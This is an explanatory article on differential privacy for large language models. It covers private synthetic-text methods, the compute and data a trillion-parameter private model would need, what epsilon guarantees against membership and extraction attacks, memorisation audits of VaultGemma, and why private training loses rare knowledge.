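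Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, found a way to use a much lower clipping limit. They also run the model on a prompt without any private note, and clip only the difference between the scores with and without the note. Most of a score reflects general knowledge of language, which the model has anyway and which needs no protection. A limit of about 1 is then enough, whereas an earlier method by Kareem Amin and colleagues, which clips the whole score, needs about 8. For a text of T tokens, the limit on the average privacy loss is

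ρ = T × C² / (2B²τ²).

With 500 tokens, C = 1, τ = 1 and 14 notes, ρ is about 1.3, which corresponds to an ε of just under 10 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding up 2Δ/τ over the tokens would give an ε of 71. With C = 8, the same guarantee would take 112 notes. The formula depends on the length of the text, so a text four times as long needs twice as many notes, but it does not depend on the size of the model or its vocabulary.

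Each artificial text uses a different set of real notes, so privacy loss doesn't accumulate from one text to the next, but the size of the dataset limits how many texts can be generated. One dataset in the paper contains 1,013 court cases, enough for only 72 texts at 14 cases each.

Vinod and colleagues tested their method by generating 1,000 medical notes of up to 500 tokens at ε = 10, mostly with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They measured quality with MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones. Their method scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 model calls per token, while Amin and colleagues' method scored about 70–72% with 64 to 128.

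The same model scored 68.6% without any private notes, so the private data added only a few points. At ε = 1 with seven notes per text, the score was 66.9%, and the private notes brought no measurable benefit. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. According to the paper, running a model eight times for each token may be too expensive for large frontier models.

A related method, *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), protects words marked as sensitive in a document included in the prompt. It runs the model with and without those words, then blends the two predictions so that the result stays within a fixed distance of the prediction made without them. This limits what a paraphrase of the document can reveal about the sensitive words, but it doesn't protect the model's training data.

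### Synthetic text that any model can train on

Once a text has a privacy guarantee, a developer can train a model of any size on it without adding more noise, because post-processing preserves the guarantee. A small model could therefore generate private text to train a frontier-sized one.

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) compares three ways of producing such text. The first is to fine-tune a model with DP-SGD and generate text from it. The second, Aug-PE, needs only ordinary access to a hosted model. It generates many texts with the model, uses noisy statistics to find those most similar to the private data, and prompts the model for variations on them. The third and most recent, EPSVec, adds noise to a summary of the private data and uses the noisy summary to steer the model's output.

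In *EPSVec*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed the summary from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They paired 500 private texts of each type with 500 texts that the model wrote, and subtracted the activations for the model's texts from those for the private texts. They clipped the differences, averaged them and added noise once. Adding the result to the model's activations as it writes pushes its text towards the style and content of the private data.

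They added noise to about 16,000 numbers per type of text, 4,096 from each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Full private fine-tuning would add noise to 8 billion. In larger models, the count grows only with the width of the layers. They also put two example texts in every prompt. The model had written these examples, and a noisy count selected the ones most similar to the private data.

The table shows results at ε = 3 with 2,000 synthetic texts per dataset. The last two columns give a small classifier's accuracy on real texts after training on synthetic or real texts.

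| Private data | MAUVE, synthetic | MAUVE, real | Classifier, synthetic | Classifier, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.8% | 89.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Business reviews | 67.3% | 95.9% | 85.8% | 93.6% |
| Biology abstracts | 60.7% | 96.6% | 85.8% | 91.8% |
| Reviews of research papers | 33.0% | 95.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |

The classifier scores depend less on the private data than they appear to. For film reviews, text that the model wrote without any private data gave a classifier accuracy of 83.2%, although its MAUVE score was only 19.2%. Using only the two selected examples, at ε = 0.1, gave 86.3%, which is higher than the full method's accuracy. Steering made the text much more realistic but did not improve classifier accuracy.

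An improved version of Amin and colleagues' token-by-token method did better on the business reviews, where it could draw on 560,000 private texts. At ε = 5, its classifier reached 91.3%, compared with 83.8% for EPSVec. But at ε = 3, it ran out of privacy budget before producing any text.

EPSVec can generate unlimited text after using its privacy budget once, but the extra text contains no further information about the private data. The data influence the text only through a few noisy vectors and the choice of two examples. These may be enough to convey a style or a mixture of topics, but probably not a large body of new facts.

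### Noise that depends on how much the outputs vary

Differential privacy has to cover the worst possible pair of neighbouring datasets, even if real data never come close to it. PAC privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas introduced, makes a different promise. It assumes that the private data come from a known random process, and it limits how much an attacker's chance of guessing something about them can rise after seeing the output. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.)

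The limit depends on the mutual information I between the data and the output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If an attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a record is in the data, the chance afterwards is at most

50% + √(I/2).

To choose the noise, the developer repeats the computation on many random draws of the data and measures how much the output varies. If it has variance λᵢ in direction i, noise with variance

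√λᵢ × (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …) / (2b)

in that direction keeps the mutual information below a budget of b. Directions in which the output never changes need no noise, so the total depends on how much the output varies and not on how many numbers it contains. The disadvantage is that the promise holds only for the assumed random process, while differential privacy holds for every dataset. *PACZero* (2026) applies PAC privacy to the fine-tuning of language models.

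In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani used it to protect generated text. Their private data were 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 test records. They formed 128 overlapping subsets, or "worlds", with each record in exactly 64 of them, and chose one world at random as the real one. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each world, starting from the smallest GPT-2 model. To produce a token, the system does the following:

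1. The public GPT-2 model selects the 200 most likely tokens.
2. Each of the 128 adapters votes for one of them.
3. The system measures how much the votes disagree, giving more weight to the worlds that an attacker would by now consider more likely to be real.
4. It adds noise in proportion to this disagreement to the real world's vote, and releases the token with the highest result.
5. It updates its estimate of what an attacker could have inferred.

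When the adapters sample at random, they all use the same random numbers, so that chance alone doesn't make them disagree.

When each of the 128 adapters voted for its most likely token, all of them agreed 83% of the time, and those tokens needed no noise. With a budget of 2⁻³² per token, the total after a million tokens is about 0.00023. The formula then limits an attacker's success to 51.08%. Public GPT-2 predicted 38.2% of next tokens correctly, and an adapter trained on all the articles predicted 43.9%. The private system predicted 42.4%, so it kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning.

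These figures look far better than anything achieved with differential privacy, and much of the difference comes from what the guarantee covers. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani assume an attacker who already has all the records and all the adapters, and who wants to know only which world is real. If the votes split evenly between two tokens, the variance is 0.5 in one direction, and the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 33,000. Each vote counts as only 1, so the system in effect chooses between the two tokens at random, which hides which world is real. But the 128 adapters still proposed both tokens, and every private record helped to train half of those adapters.

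In one of their own tests, they made the adapters for the worlds containing a test record always vote for a secret token from it. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶, the system released the secret token about half the time, whether or not the record was in the real world. An attacker learned almost nothing about membership but could still obtain the secret. Under differential privacy with a small ε, a token that the model would almost never produce without the record would also be rare with it.

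This difference matters for their comparison with PMixED, a differentially private method by James Flemings and colleagues that blends the predictions of several fine-tuned models with those of a public one. PMixED has to divide a fixed budget among all the tokens it will release, so the more tokens it releases, the closer its predictions must stay to the public model's. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani limited an attacker's success to 73% for both systems, which corresponds to an ε of about 1. PMixED kept at most 56% of its possible gain when releasing 100 tokens and 1–3% when releasing a million, while the PAC system kept 98% throughout. But they tested their own version of PMixED with at most 32 models, and the original used 80. They also acknowledge that differential privacy is the stronger guarantee.

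### The cost for a frontier-sized model

Running many models or prompts for each token multiplies the cost of serving users. Running the 128 adapters took only five times as long as running a single model, because GPT-2 is so small that one modern chip can run all 128 at once. A frontier-sized model already makes heavy use of its hardware, so the cost could be much closer to 128 times that of a single model.

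A company also has to keep the teachers and adapters secret, because they train without noise and may have memorised private records. Anyone who steals their weights can search them for those records, and the guarantee no longer applies. Methods that put private records only in prompts don't have this weakness, but the company still has to store and guard the records. Students trained with PATE and models trained on differentially private synthetic text remain protected even if their weights become public.

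The language model methods here all start from a publicly pretrained model, so Tramèr and colleagues' objections apply to them too. Extending PATE to pretraining would require dividing the text among teachers. If 250 teachers shared VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens, each would get 52 billion, which at the usual 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model of only 2.6 billion parameters. Using larger teachers would not require adding more noise to the vote, but there would not be enough text to train them well.

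## Whether there is enough data and compute for a frontier-sized private model

Whether data and compute can overcome the noise in the largest models depends on how much text and computing power exist and how fast the need for them grows with the number of parameters. The supply is much easier to estimate than the need.

### The size of current models

The largest open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, now have between one and three trillion parameters.

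| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |

The Kimi K3 figures come from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and the DeepSeek figures come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot's newest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, has been developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

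All four models in the table use a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token.

In a dense model such as VaultGemma, every token uses every parameter, so the parameter count determines both the compute and the noise. In a mixture-of-experts model, compute grows with the number of active parameters, but noise grows with the total number, because DP-SGD has to add noise even to experts that no record in the batch used. Leaving those experts without noise would reveal that they had not been used.

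Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The model has 32 billion active parameters, so training took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. That is only nine times VaultGemma's compute, although Kimi K2 has a thousand times as many total parameters.

The largest training runs use far more compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These figures are uncertain because many developers disclose little, and Epoch AI has had to infer the compute of some models from their benchmark scores.

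A frontier model doesn't necessarily need a record-sized training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes a recent Anthropic statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released this year, so the largest ones may have used more.

### VaultGemma's settings at a trillion parameters

The length of VaultGemma's noise vector was about 4% of the clipping length. With the same batch size and noise multiplier, a trillion-parameter model's noise vector would be √1,000 ≈ 32 times as long, or about 1.2 times the clipping length. That is longer than the averaged gradient can be.

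A developer could bring the noise back to 4% with batches 32 times larger:

1. The batch grows from 517,989 sequences to about 16.4 million, or 16.8 billion tokens.
2. Over 100,000 steps, the model processes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 1.7 quadrillion.
3. For a dense model, this takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁸ FLOPs.

The table repeats the calculation for mixture-of-experts models with the proportions of Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

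| | VaultGemma | Like Kimi K2 | Like Kimi K3 | Dense, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise length at VaultGemma's settings | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Batch that restores 0.04 | 0.5 million | 16 million | 27 million | 16 million |
| Tokens processed | 53 trillion | 1.7 quadrillion | 2.8 quadrillion | 1.7 quadrillion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

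The dense model needs 20 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 20-fold in a little under two years. A model like Kimi K2 needs less compute than Grok 4 used. Compute alone therefore doesn't rule out a private model with a trillion parameters.

However, the private version of Kimi K2 would take more than 100 times the compute of the original. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. If Mistral used about as much text as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, a private version of Mistral's model would take about 18 years to train on the same GPUs.

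These estimates leave out the extra work of clipping gradients in a model spread over many chips. McKenna and colleagues say this overhead needs more careful study.

The mixture-of-experts figures are also less reliable because each expert learns from only a small share of the tokens. Its part of the averaged gradient may therefore be weaker than in a dense model, while the noise in each coordinate is the same. VaultGemma and the BERT models used to fit the scaling laws are all dense, so they provide no evidence of how much this matters.

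### The supply of text

Larger batches preserve the guarantee at the same noise multiplier only if the dataset grows in proportion, so that each sequence's chance of entering a batch stays the same. VaultGemma's dataset has 13 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model would need about 411 trillion, and a model of Kimi K3's size would need nearly 700 trillion.

Current models train on much less. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that its August 2026 model trained on 12.5 trillion, which would be more than 15 trillion with other models' tokenizers. About 70% of that text came from collections that Nvidia had released publicly.

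More text exists, but developers usually discard most unfiltered web text because it is repetitive or useless. DCLM-Pool, an unfiltered collection of web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, has 240 trillion tokens. If a fifth of it were good enough to keep, that would leave about 48 trillion tokens.

A developer with fewer than 411 trillion tokens could raise the noise multiplier and use even larger batches, but there is a limit to how much this can reduce the noise length. With VaultGemma's dataset, number of steps and guarantee, the formula for very large batches puts that limit at about 0.06 for a trillion parameters. Reaching 0.04 would take at least about 20 trillion tokens.

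Training on 1.7 quadrillion tokens would also require about 35 passes over a 48-trillion-token dataset, compared with four for VaultGemma. In ordinary training, about five passes do little harm and about 15 are still useful. Repetition may be less harmful in private training, because the noise makes it hard for the model to memorise individual texts, but the scaling-law experiments don't test this.

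### A much milder estimate

All these figures assume that the noise vector has to stay equally short as the model grows. McKenna and colleagues' own data suggest that this requirement is too strict. In an appendix, they fitted a formula to the losses of their BERT models:

L = E + A/M^0.47 + B/N^0.12 + C × s^0.95 × M^0.07.

Here M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training examples, s is the noise-batch ratio after an S-shaped transformation, and E, A, B and C are fitted constants. The last term is the harm from noise. At a fixed noise-batch ratio, it grows only as M^0.07, so noise does about 1.6 times as much harm to a model 1,000 times larger, even though the noise vector is 32 times as long.

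At noise levels like VaultGemma's, the last term is roughly proportional to the noise-batch ratio to the power 0.6, so the ratio has to fall by a factor of only about 2.3 to cancel the factor of 1.6. A batch of 1.2 million sequences would be enough for a trillion-parameter model, and 29 trillion tokens of text would keep the sampling rate unchanged. Training would take about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for a dense model, or 2 × 10²⁵ for one like Kimi K2.

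| At a trillion parameters | Same noise length | Same fitted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Batch (sequences) | 16 million | 1.2 million |
| Text at VaultGemma's sampling rate | 411 trillion tokens | 29 trillion tokens |
| Compute, dense | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Compute, like Kimi K2 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

If the milder estimate is right, a company could probably train such a model today. But that estimate applies a small exponent from models with fewer than a billion parameters to one with a trillion. McKenna and colleagues say that they did not choose the transformation in a very principled way. A slightly different exponent would change the answer a lot. With M^0.2 instead of M^0.07, the ratio would have to fall about tenfold.

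Keeping the harm from noise constant may also not be enough. Adding parameters helps less as models grow, so an amount of noise that a small model can tolerate could cancel most of the benefit of using a much larger one. VaultGemma, the starting point for both estimates, already performs much worse than ordinary models of its size.

### When each person is one record

VaultGemma's guarantee protects single sequences. If it had to protect everything one person wrote, each person would count as one record, and more text from the same people would not add records. The model's 12.7 billion training sequences already outnumber the world's population of about 8 billion.

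McKenna and colleagues assume this kind of guarantee when they suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOPs to train a billion-parameter model. They contrast this with a scaling law for ordinary training, which recommends a model of about 20 billion parameters for 2 billion examples.

At least three rules can extend their suggestion to larger models with the same ε. The mildest keeps the fitted harm from noise constant. A stricter rule keeps the length of the noise vector constant, which requires the number of people to grow with the square root of the number of parameters.

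The third is to extend the trend in the best model sizes that McKenna and colleagues found. At ε = 4, the best size grew 17-fold between 1 million and 100 million records. At ε = 1, it grew nearly eightfold between 10 million and 100 million records. The last column of the table assumes about 17,000 training tokens per parameter, as in the original suggestion.

| Parameters | People, same fitted harm | People, same noise length | People, trend in best size | FLOPs, dense |
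|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 10²³ |
| 100 billion | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | 180 billion to 1.7 trillion | 10²⁷ |
| 1 trillion | 2.3 billion | 32 billion | 2.5 to 69 trillion | 10²⁹ |

The estimates for a trillion-parameter model range from a quarter of the world's population to thousands of times that population. The estimate based on the trend in best sizes is the least reliable, partly because the experiments may have been too small to reveal a best size above 330 million parameters. The trend also concerns only the best size for a given amount of data. A larger model can still work, but a smaller one would do better for the same compute.

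With data from everyone on Earth, the constant-noise-length rule allows a model of about 64 billion parameters, while the trend in best model sizes suggests about 4 to 6 billion. Even a company with a billion users would have trouble approaching these sizes, since it would need permission to use their text and enough useful text from each user.

A large amount of text per person lets the developer get a more useful gradient from each person. The gradient from a single sequence consists mostly of details peculiar to that sequence, and clipping shrinks the useful part along with the rest. Averaging the gradients from 100 of a person's sequences before clipping cancels many of those details, so more of the clipped gradient points in a direction that improves the model generally. This takes 100 times as much compute per person as using one sequence, and it can't remove what is peculiar to the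 person, such as their favourite subjects.

### Why the real requirement could be lower or higher

A company that wanted the best private model for its money would probably train one with fewer than a trillion parameters. Private training usually works best with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. At those ratios, Grok 4's training compute would suit a dense model of about 29 to 290 billion parameters. The best ratio rises with compute, so the best size is likely to be near the lower end of that range or below it.

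Under the milder estimate, a dense trillion-parameter model would have only about 120 tokens per parameter, far below that range. It might be trainable and still do worse than a smaller model with the same budget.

The requirement would be much lower if the number of directions that matter did not grow with model size, because the noise-batch ratio would not have to fall. A dense trillion-parameter model could then use VaultGemma's batch size and dataset, and training it would take 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Better algorithms, such as those that use correlated noise, could also lower the requirement.

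On the other hand, Menart and Nikolov's bound for hard convex problems grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If language model pretraining resembles those problems, DP-SGD can't avoid processing about 32 times as much text.

### Experiments that could decide the question

Most of the disagreement is about how fast the harm from noise grows with model size at a fixed noise-batch ratio. Researchers could measure this above a billion parameters without training a large private model, using McKenna and colleagues' method of small batches with very little noise.

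Comparing runs with and without noise at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would show whether the harm from noise grows as slowly as M^0.07. With batches of 1,024 sequences, a noise multiplier of about 0.0012 matches VaultGemma's noise-batch ratio. A run of 100,000 steps would process 105 billion tokens. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, that takes about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, a fifth of VaultGemma's compute. Each size would need several runs to find a good learning rate.

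Small batches predict the results of large ones imperfectly, as McKenna and colleagues found with their smallest model. The problem was milder in BERT-Large, where it appeared only at the highest of the three noise levels they tested. This is encouraging for experiments with larger models, but those would still need a few runs with large batches as a check.

Two other measurements would narrow the estimates of how much text a private model needs. Researchers could train privately on the same text for 4, 35 and 130 passes, holding the noise-batch ratio constant, to measure how far repetition can replace new text. They could also hold the total amount of text constant and vary the number of people who wrote it, with a privacy guarantee for each person. For mixture-of-experts models, they could keep the active parameters fixed and add experts, to find out whether noise in rarely used experts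 does as much harm as noise elsewhere.

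## What the guarantee covers at the settings in use, and what is lost

VaultGemma has an ε of 2, many fine-tuning experiments use 8, and McKenna and colleagues suggest about 10 for a model trained on data from a billion people. How much protection these values give someone in the data depends on the kind of attack and on how much of that person's text counts as one record.

### What ε means for an attacker

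A membership test examines a model and guesses whether a certain record was in its training data. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the test recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the event that the test answers "yes" gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

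The factor e^ε is about 7.4 at ε = 2, 2,981 at ε = 8 and 22,026 at ε = 10. Applying the definition to the answer "no" gives a second limit, which matters when the first exceeds 100%. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sets out both limits. The table shows the highest true-positive rate that the two limits together allow, ignoring δ.

| False-positive rate | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
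|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4% | 99.97% | 99.996% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 30% | 99.995% |
| 0.001% | 0.007% | 3% | 22% |

At ε = 2, a test that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training set can correctly flag at most 7.4% of the records in it. At ε = 8, it could in principle flag nearly all the training records.

DP-SGD usually protects people better than the table suggests, because ε and δ describe only one point on the privacy-loss curve. If the total privacy loss follows the bell curve described earlier, the attacker must tell apart two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres μ apart. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) gives the formula for this case. With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 1.7, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate can recognise only about 25% of the training records, which is still a serious leak but far below 99.97%.

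Extracting a secret is harder than detecting membership. If someone who has never seen a record could guess a secret in it with probability p, their chance after examining the model is at most e^ε × p + δ. Leaving out δ, the limit for a random four-digit PIN (p = 1/10,000) is 0.07% at ε = 2 and 30% at ε = 8. At ε = 10 the formula exceeds 100%, so there is practically no limit. For a random ten-digit number, the limit at ε = 10 is still only about 0.0002%.

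By Che and colleagues' rule, a secret needs about 9.5 bits of unpredictability at ε = 2, 18 bits at ε = 8 and 21 bits at ε = 10 to keep an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try below 1%. A random four-digit PIN has about 13 bits and a random ten-digit number about 33. A guarantee with a large ε can therefore protect a long random secret even when it does little to hide whether the secret's owner is in the data.

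### What counts as one record

These limits apply to one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* reports that the team packed several short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several. They also sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times in the worst case but fewer than three times for most sources. If the same text appears in two sequences, the guarantee treats them as separate records.

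The guarantee is weaker for text in five sequences. Removing one sequence from the dataset can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e², or about 7. Removing all five, one after another, can change it by a factor of up to (e²)⁵ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the effective ε is 10. VaultGemma's δ also grows about 3,400-fold, to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

A document of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences, so this calculation applies to it even if the team sampled it only once. If they sampled it seven times, it fills about 35 sequences, and the effective ε is 70. Multiplying ε by the number of copies is somewhat pessimistic. Che and colleagues prove that, for two or more copies and one common measure of memorisation, no algorithm with pure DP reaches the limit this rule gives. But when the rule gives an ε of 70, even a much tighter one would guarantee little protection.

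According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if information about a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model responds almost as if it had never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. This is as true of a home address posted on thirty web pages as it is of the capital of France. The announcement says that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where data clearly belong to particular users, but web text usually isn't labeled by user.

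### Whether VaultGemma has memorised its training text

Google tested VaultGemma on roughly a million samples from across its training data. For each one, the team gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and approximate ones, which could differ from the original by up to 10%. They detected no memorisation of either kind, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

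Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) got a very different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* by choosing the test strings differently. They used a public benchmark drawn from the Pile, a large open collection of text for training language models. Each of their 14,460 strings of 100 tokens occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first half has only one continuation there. They left out strings that repeat themselves. The table gives the share of strings that each model completed.

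| Model | Exact match | Match within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per string, VaultGemma's exact matches rose to 9.8% and those of Gemma 2 2B to 13.6%.

Both results can be correct. Most of Google's samples probably came from text that occurs once or a few times, where an ε of 2 gives real protection. A string that occurs in five sequences has an effective ε of at least 10. The benchmark also contains only strings that a language model can be made to produce, so it selects for text that is easy to extract. Such strings must have been very rare in Google's sample, because at a rate of 7.6%, even a hundred of them would have produced about eight exact matches.

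Diwan and colleagues could not check whether VaultGemma had trained on their strings, because Google has not released the training data. A string that occurs five times in the Pile might occur hundreds of times in Google's dataset, or never. Models can also complete some predictable text they have not seen. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is also imperfect, because that model is twice as large and larger models memorise more.

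In one of their examples, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half exactly. There are about 10²⁴ possible second halves, so the model must have learned this one from its training data. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, but at VaultGemma's ε and δ, a model could reliably learn such a string only if it occurred in about a dozen or more training sequences.

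Diwan and colleagues' evidence about personal information is much weaker. They gave the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is", and two of the answers matched real people's public details. The prompts combined six templates with ten names, so at most 60 were different, and the model gave the same answer each time a prompt recurred. They acknowledge that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation.

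Hashes could also help settle the dispute. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) compares hashes from the training data with newly generated ones of the same format. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the real hashes, it has memorised them. The method needs no retraining and can give a lower bound on ε. But the auditor has to know which hashes were in the training data, so for VaultGemma only Google could apply it with confidence. Google could also count how often each hash occurs and measure how memorisation rises with the number of copies.

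### How measured leakage compares with the formal bound

A privacy audit measures how much a trained model actually leaks. The auditor plants test records, called canaries, in the training data and runs a membership test on them. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

The formal analysis of DP-SGD gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the audit's lower bound is above the formal upper bound, there is an error in the proof or the software.

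The result of an audit depends heavily on the canaries. Earlier audits of language models used random tokens, while Panda and colleagues added a single very rare token to an ordinary piece of text. On a small model trained without privacy, they recognised 49.6% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the earlier approach. Without allowing for sampling error, these rates imply an ε of at least 3.9 for their method and 1.4 for the earlier one. In their audit of a model trained privately at ε = 4, they found an ε of about 1.

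That gap could mean that the formal bound is too pessimistic or that the attack was too weak. Audits of other models suggest that the bound is nearly tight in the worst case. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) reports that earlier audits came within about 30% of the formal ε in several settings. Some of those audits let the attacker choose a canary's gradient directly, which an outsider normally can't do, but others used only the final model.

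A low audit result can also be misleading. Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD to filter out unusual records during training, which removes most canaries. The formal ε stayed the same and accuracy barely fell, but the measured ε dropped to about zero in their main tests. They acknowledge that the filtered algorithm may really be more private, or that existing audits may miss what it leaks.

### The case for a large ε

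Some researchers argue that an ε of 8 or 10 gives good protection in practice because the formal bound assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that the analysis of DP-SGD assumes the attacker can see the model after every training step. Companies normally release only the final model, and some let users see only its answers.

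The attacker in the formal definition also knows every record in the dataset except the one in question. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows only what kind of data the developer used. This attacker cannot be sure whether a change in the model came from the target's record or from another unknown record. That uncertainty acts like extra noise, so the same ε protects the target better. The argument is weaker for very unusual records, because few others could have had the same effect on the model.

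Recent fine-tuning experiments support the practical case. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models, with 1 to 50 copies of each. Without private fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 95% of those with 20 copies. VaultGemma, whose privacy guarantee covers only its pretraining data, revealed 46% of those with 50 copies. With private fine-tuning at ε = 5, none of the models revealed any of these details in 9,600 tests. The noise was essential, since clipping alone did not prevent extraction.

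The formal guarantee can't explain all of this success. With 50 copies, the effective ε is 250, which permits any amount of leakage. The models may have revealed nothing partly because they learned so little. On MNLI, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing. Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples, which is very small for private training.

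Models that learn more under the same guarantee can leak much more. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on profiles of fictional authors and asked the resulting models which genre each author wrote in. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 8, and discarded models that had learned the task poorly. Some of the remaining models revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed very few.

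Genres are easier to guess than phone numbers, and the dataset contained several paraphrased versions of each profile, so the formal guarantee gave these secrets little protection. How much leaked then depended on the training settings, and larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorisation. Hu and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't test one model at a given ε and assume that every other model with the same ε is equally safe. This is a particular concern for very large private models, which need huge batches to learn well.

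Leakage also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a model pretrained on the Pile. They measured the AUC of membership attacks, which is the probability that an attack ranks a training record above one from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. At ε = 8, their strongest attack averaged 0.78 on data similar to the Pile and 0.73 on other data. A simpler attack averaged 0.55 and 0.51, respectively.

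At ε = 0.1, the formal guarantee limits an attack's expected AUC to about 0.525, but the strongest attack averaged 0.64 on data similar to the Pile. If the training software worked correctly, leakage from the private model can't explain a score that high. The attack also uses a second model trained on another part of the same data, which may have helped it tell the two groups of records apart.

### Why rare knowledge is lost

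Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one record, whether that record contains a private phone number or a useful fact. If a question has 10,000 equally plausible answers and only one training sequence contains the right one, a model trained at ε = 2 has at most about a 0.07% chance of giving it. If five sequences contain the answer, the guarantee no longer limits that chance. This weakening with repetition allows the model to learn common facts but also leaves repeated secrets exposed.

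Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that this loss can be unavoidable, because accurate learning sometimes requires memorisation. Many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a huge number of rare ones. A collection of bird photographs, for example, might include thousands of species that appear only once. A learner can't work out a general rule for recognising a species from one photograph. It also can't tell whether the photograph is a fluke or the only example of a species that will appear again, so the best policy is to memorise the label in case it does.

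Suppose some kinds of example appear exactly once in training, and let τ be the average share of future examples that belong to each of these kinds. Each one the model fails to memorise adds about τ to its error rate. In a dataset of a million photographs with 200,000 species that appear once, τ might be 1 in 2 million. A model that memorised none of these species would then have an error rate about 10 percentage points higher. A private model with a small ε can't reliably memorise their labels, so it would incur most of that error. Collecting more data helps with the species already in the dataset, but it also adds new ones that appear only once.

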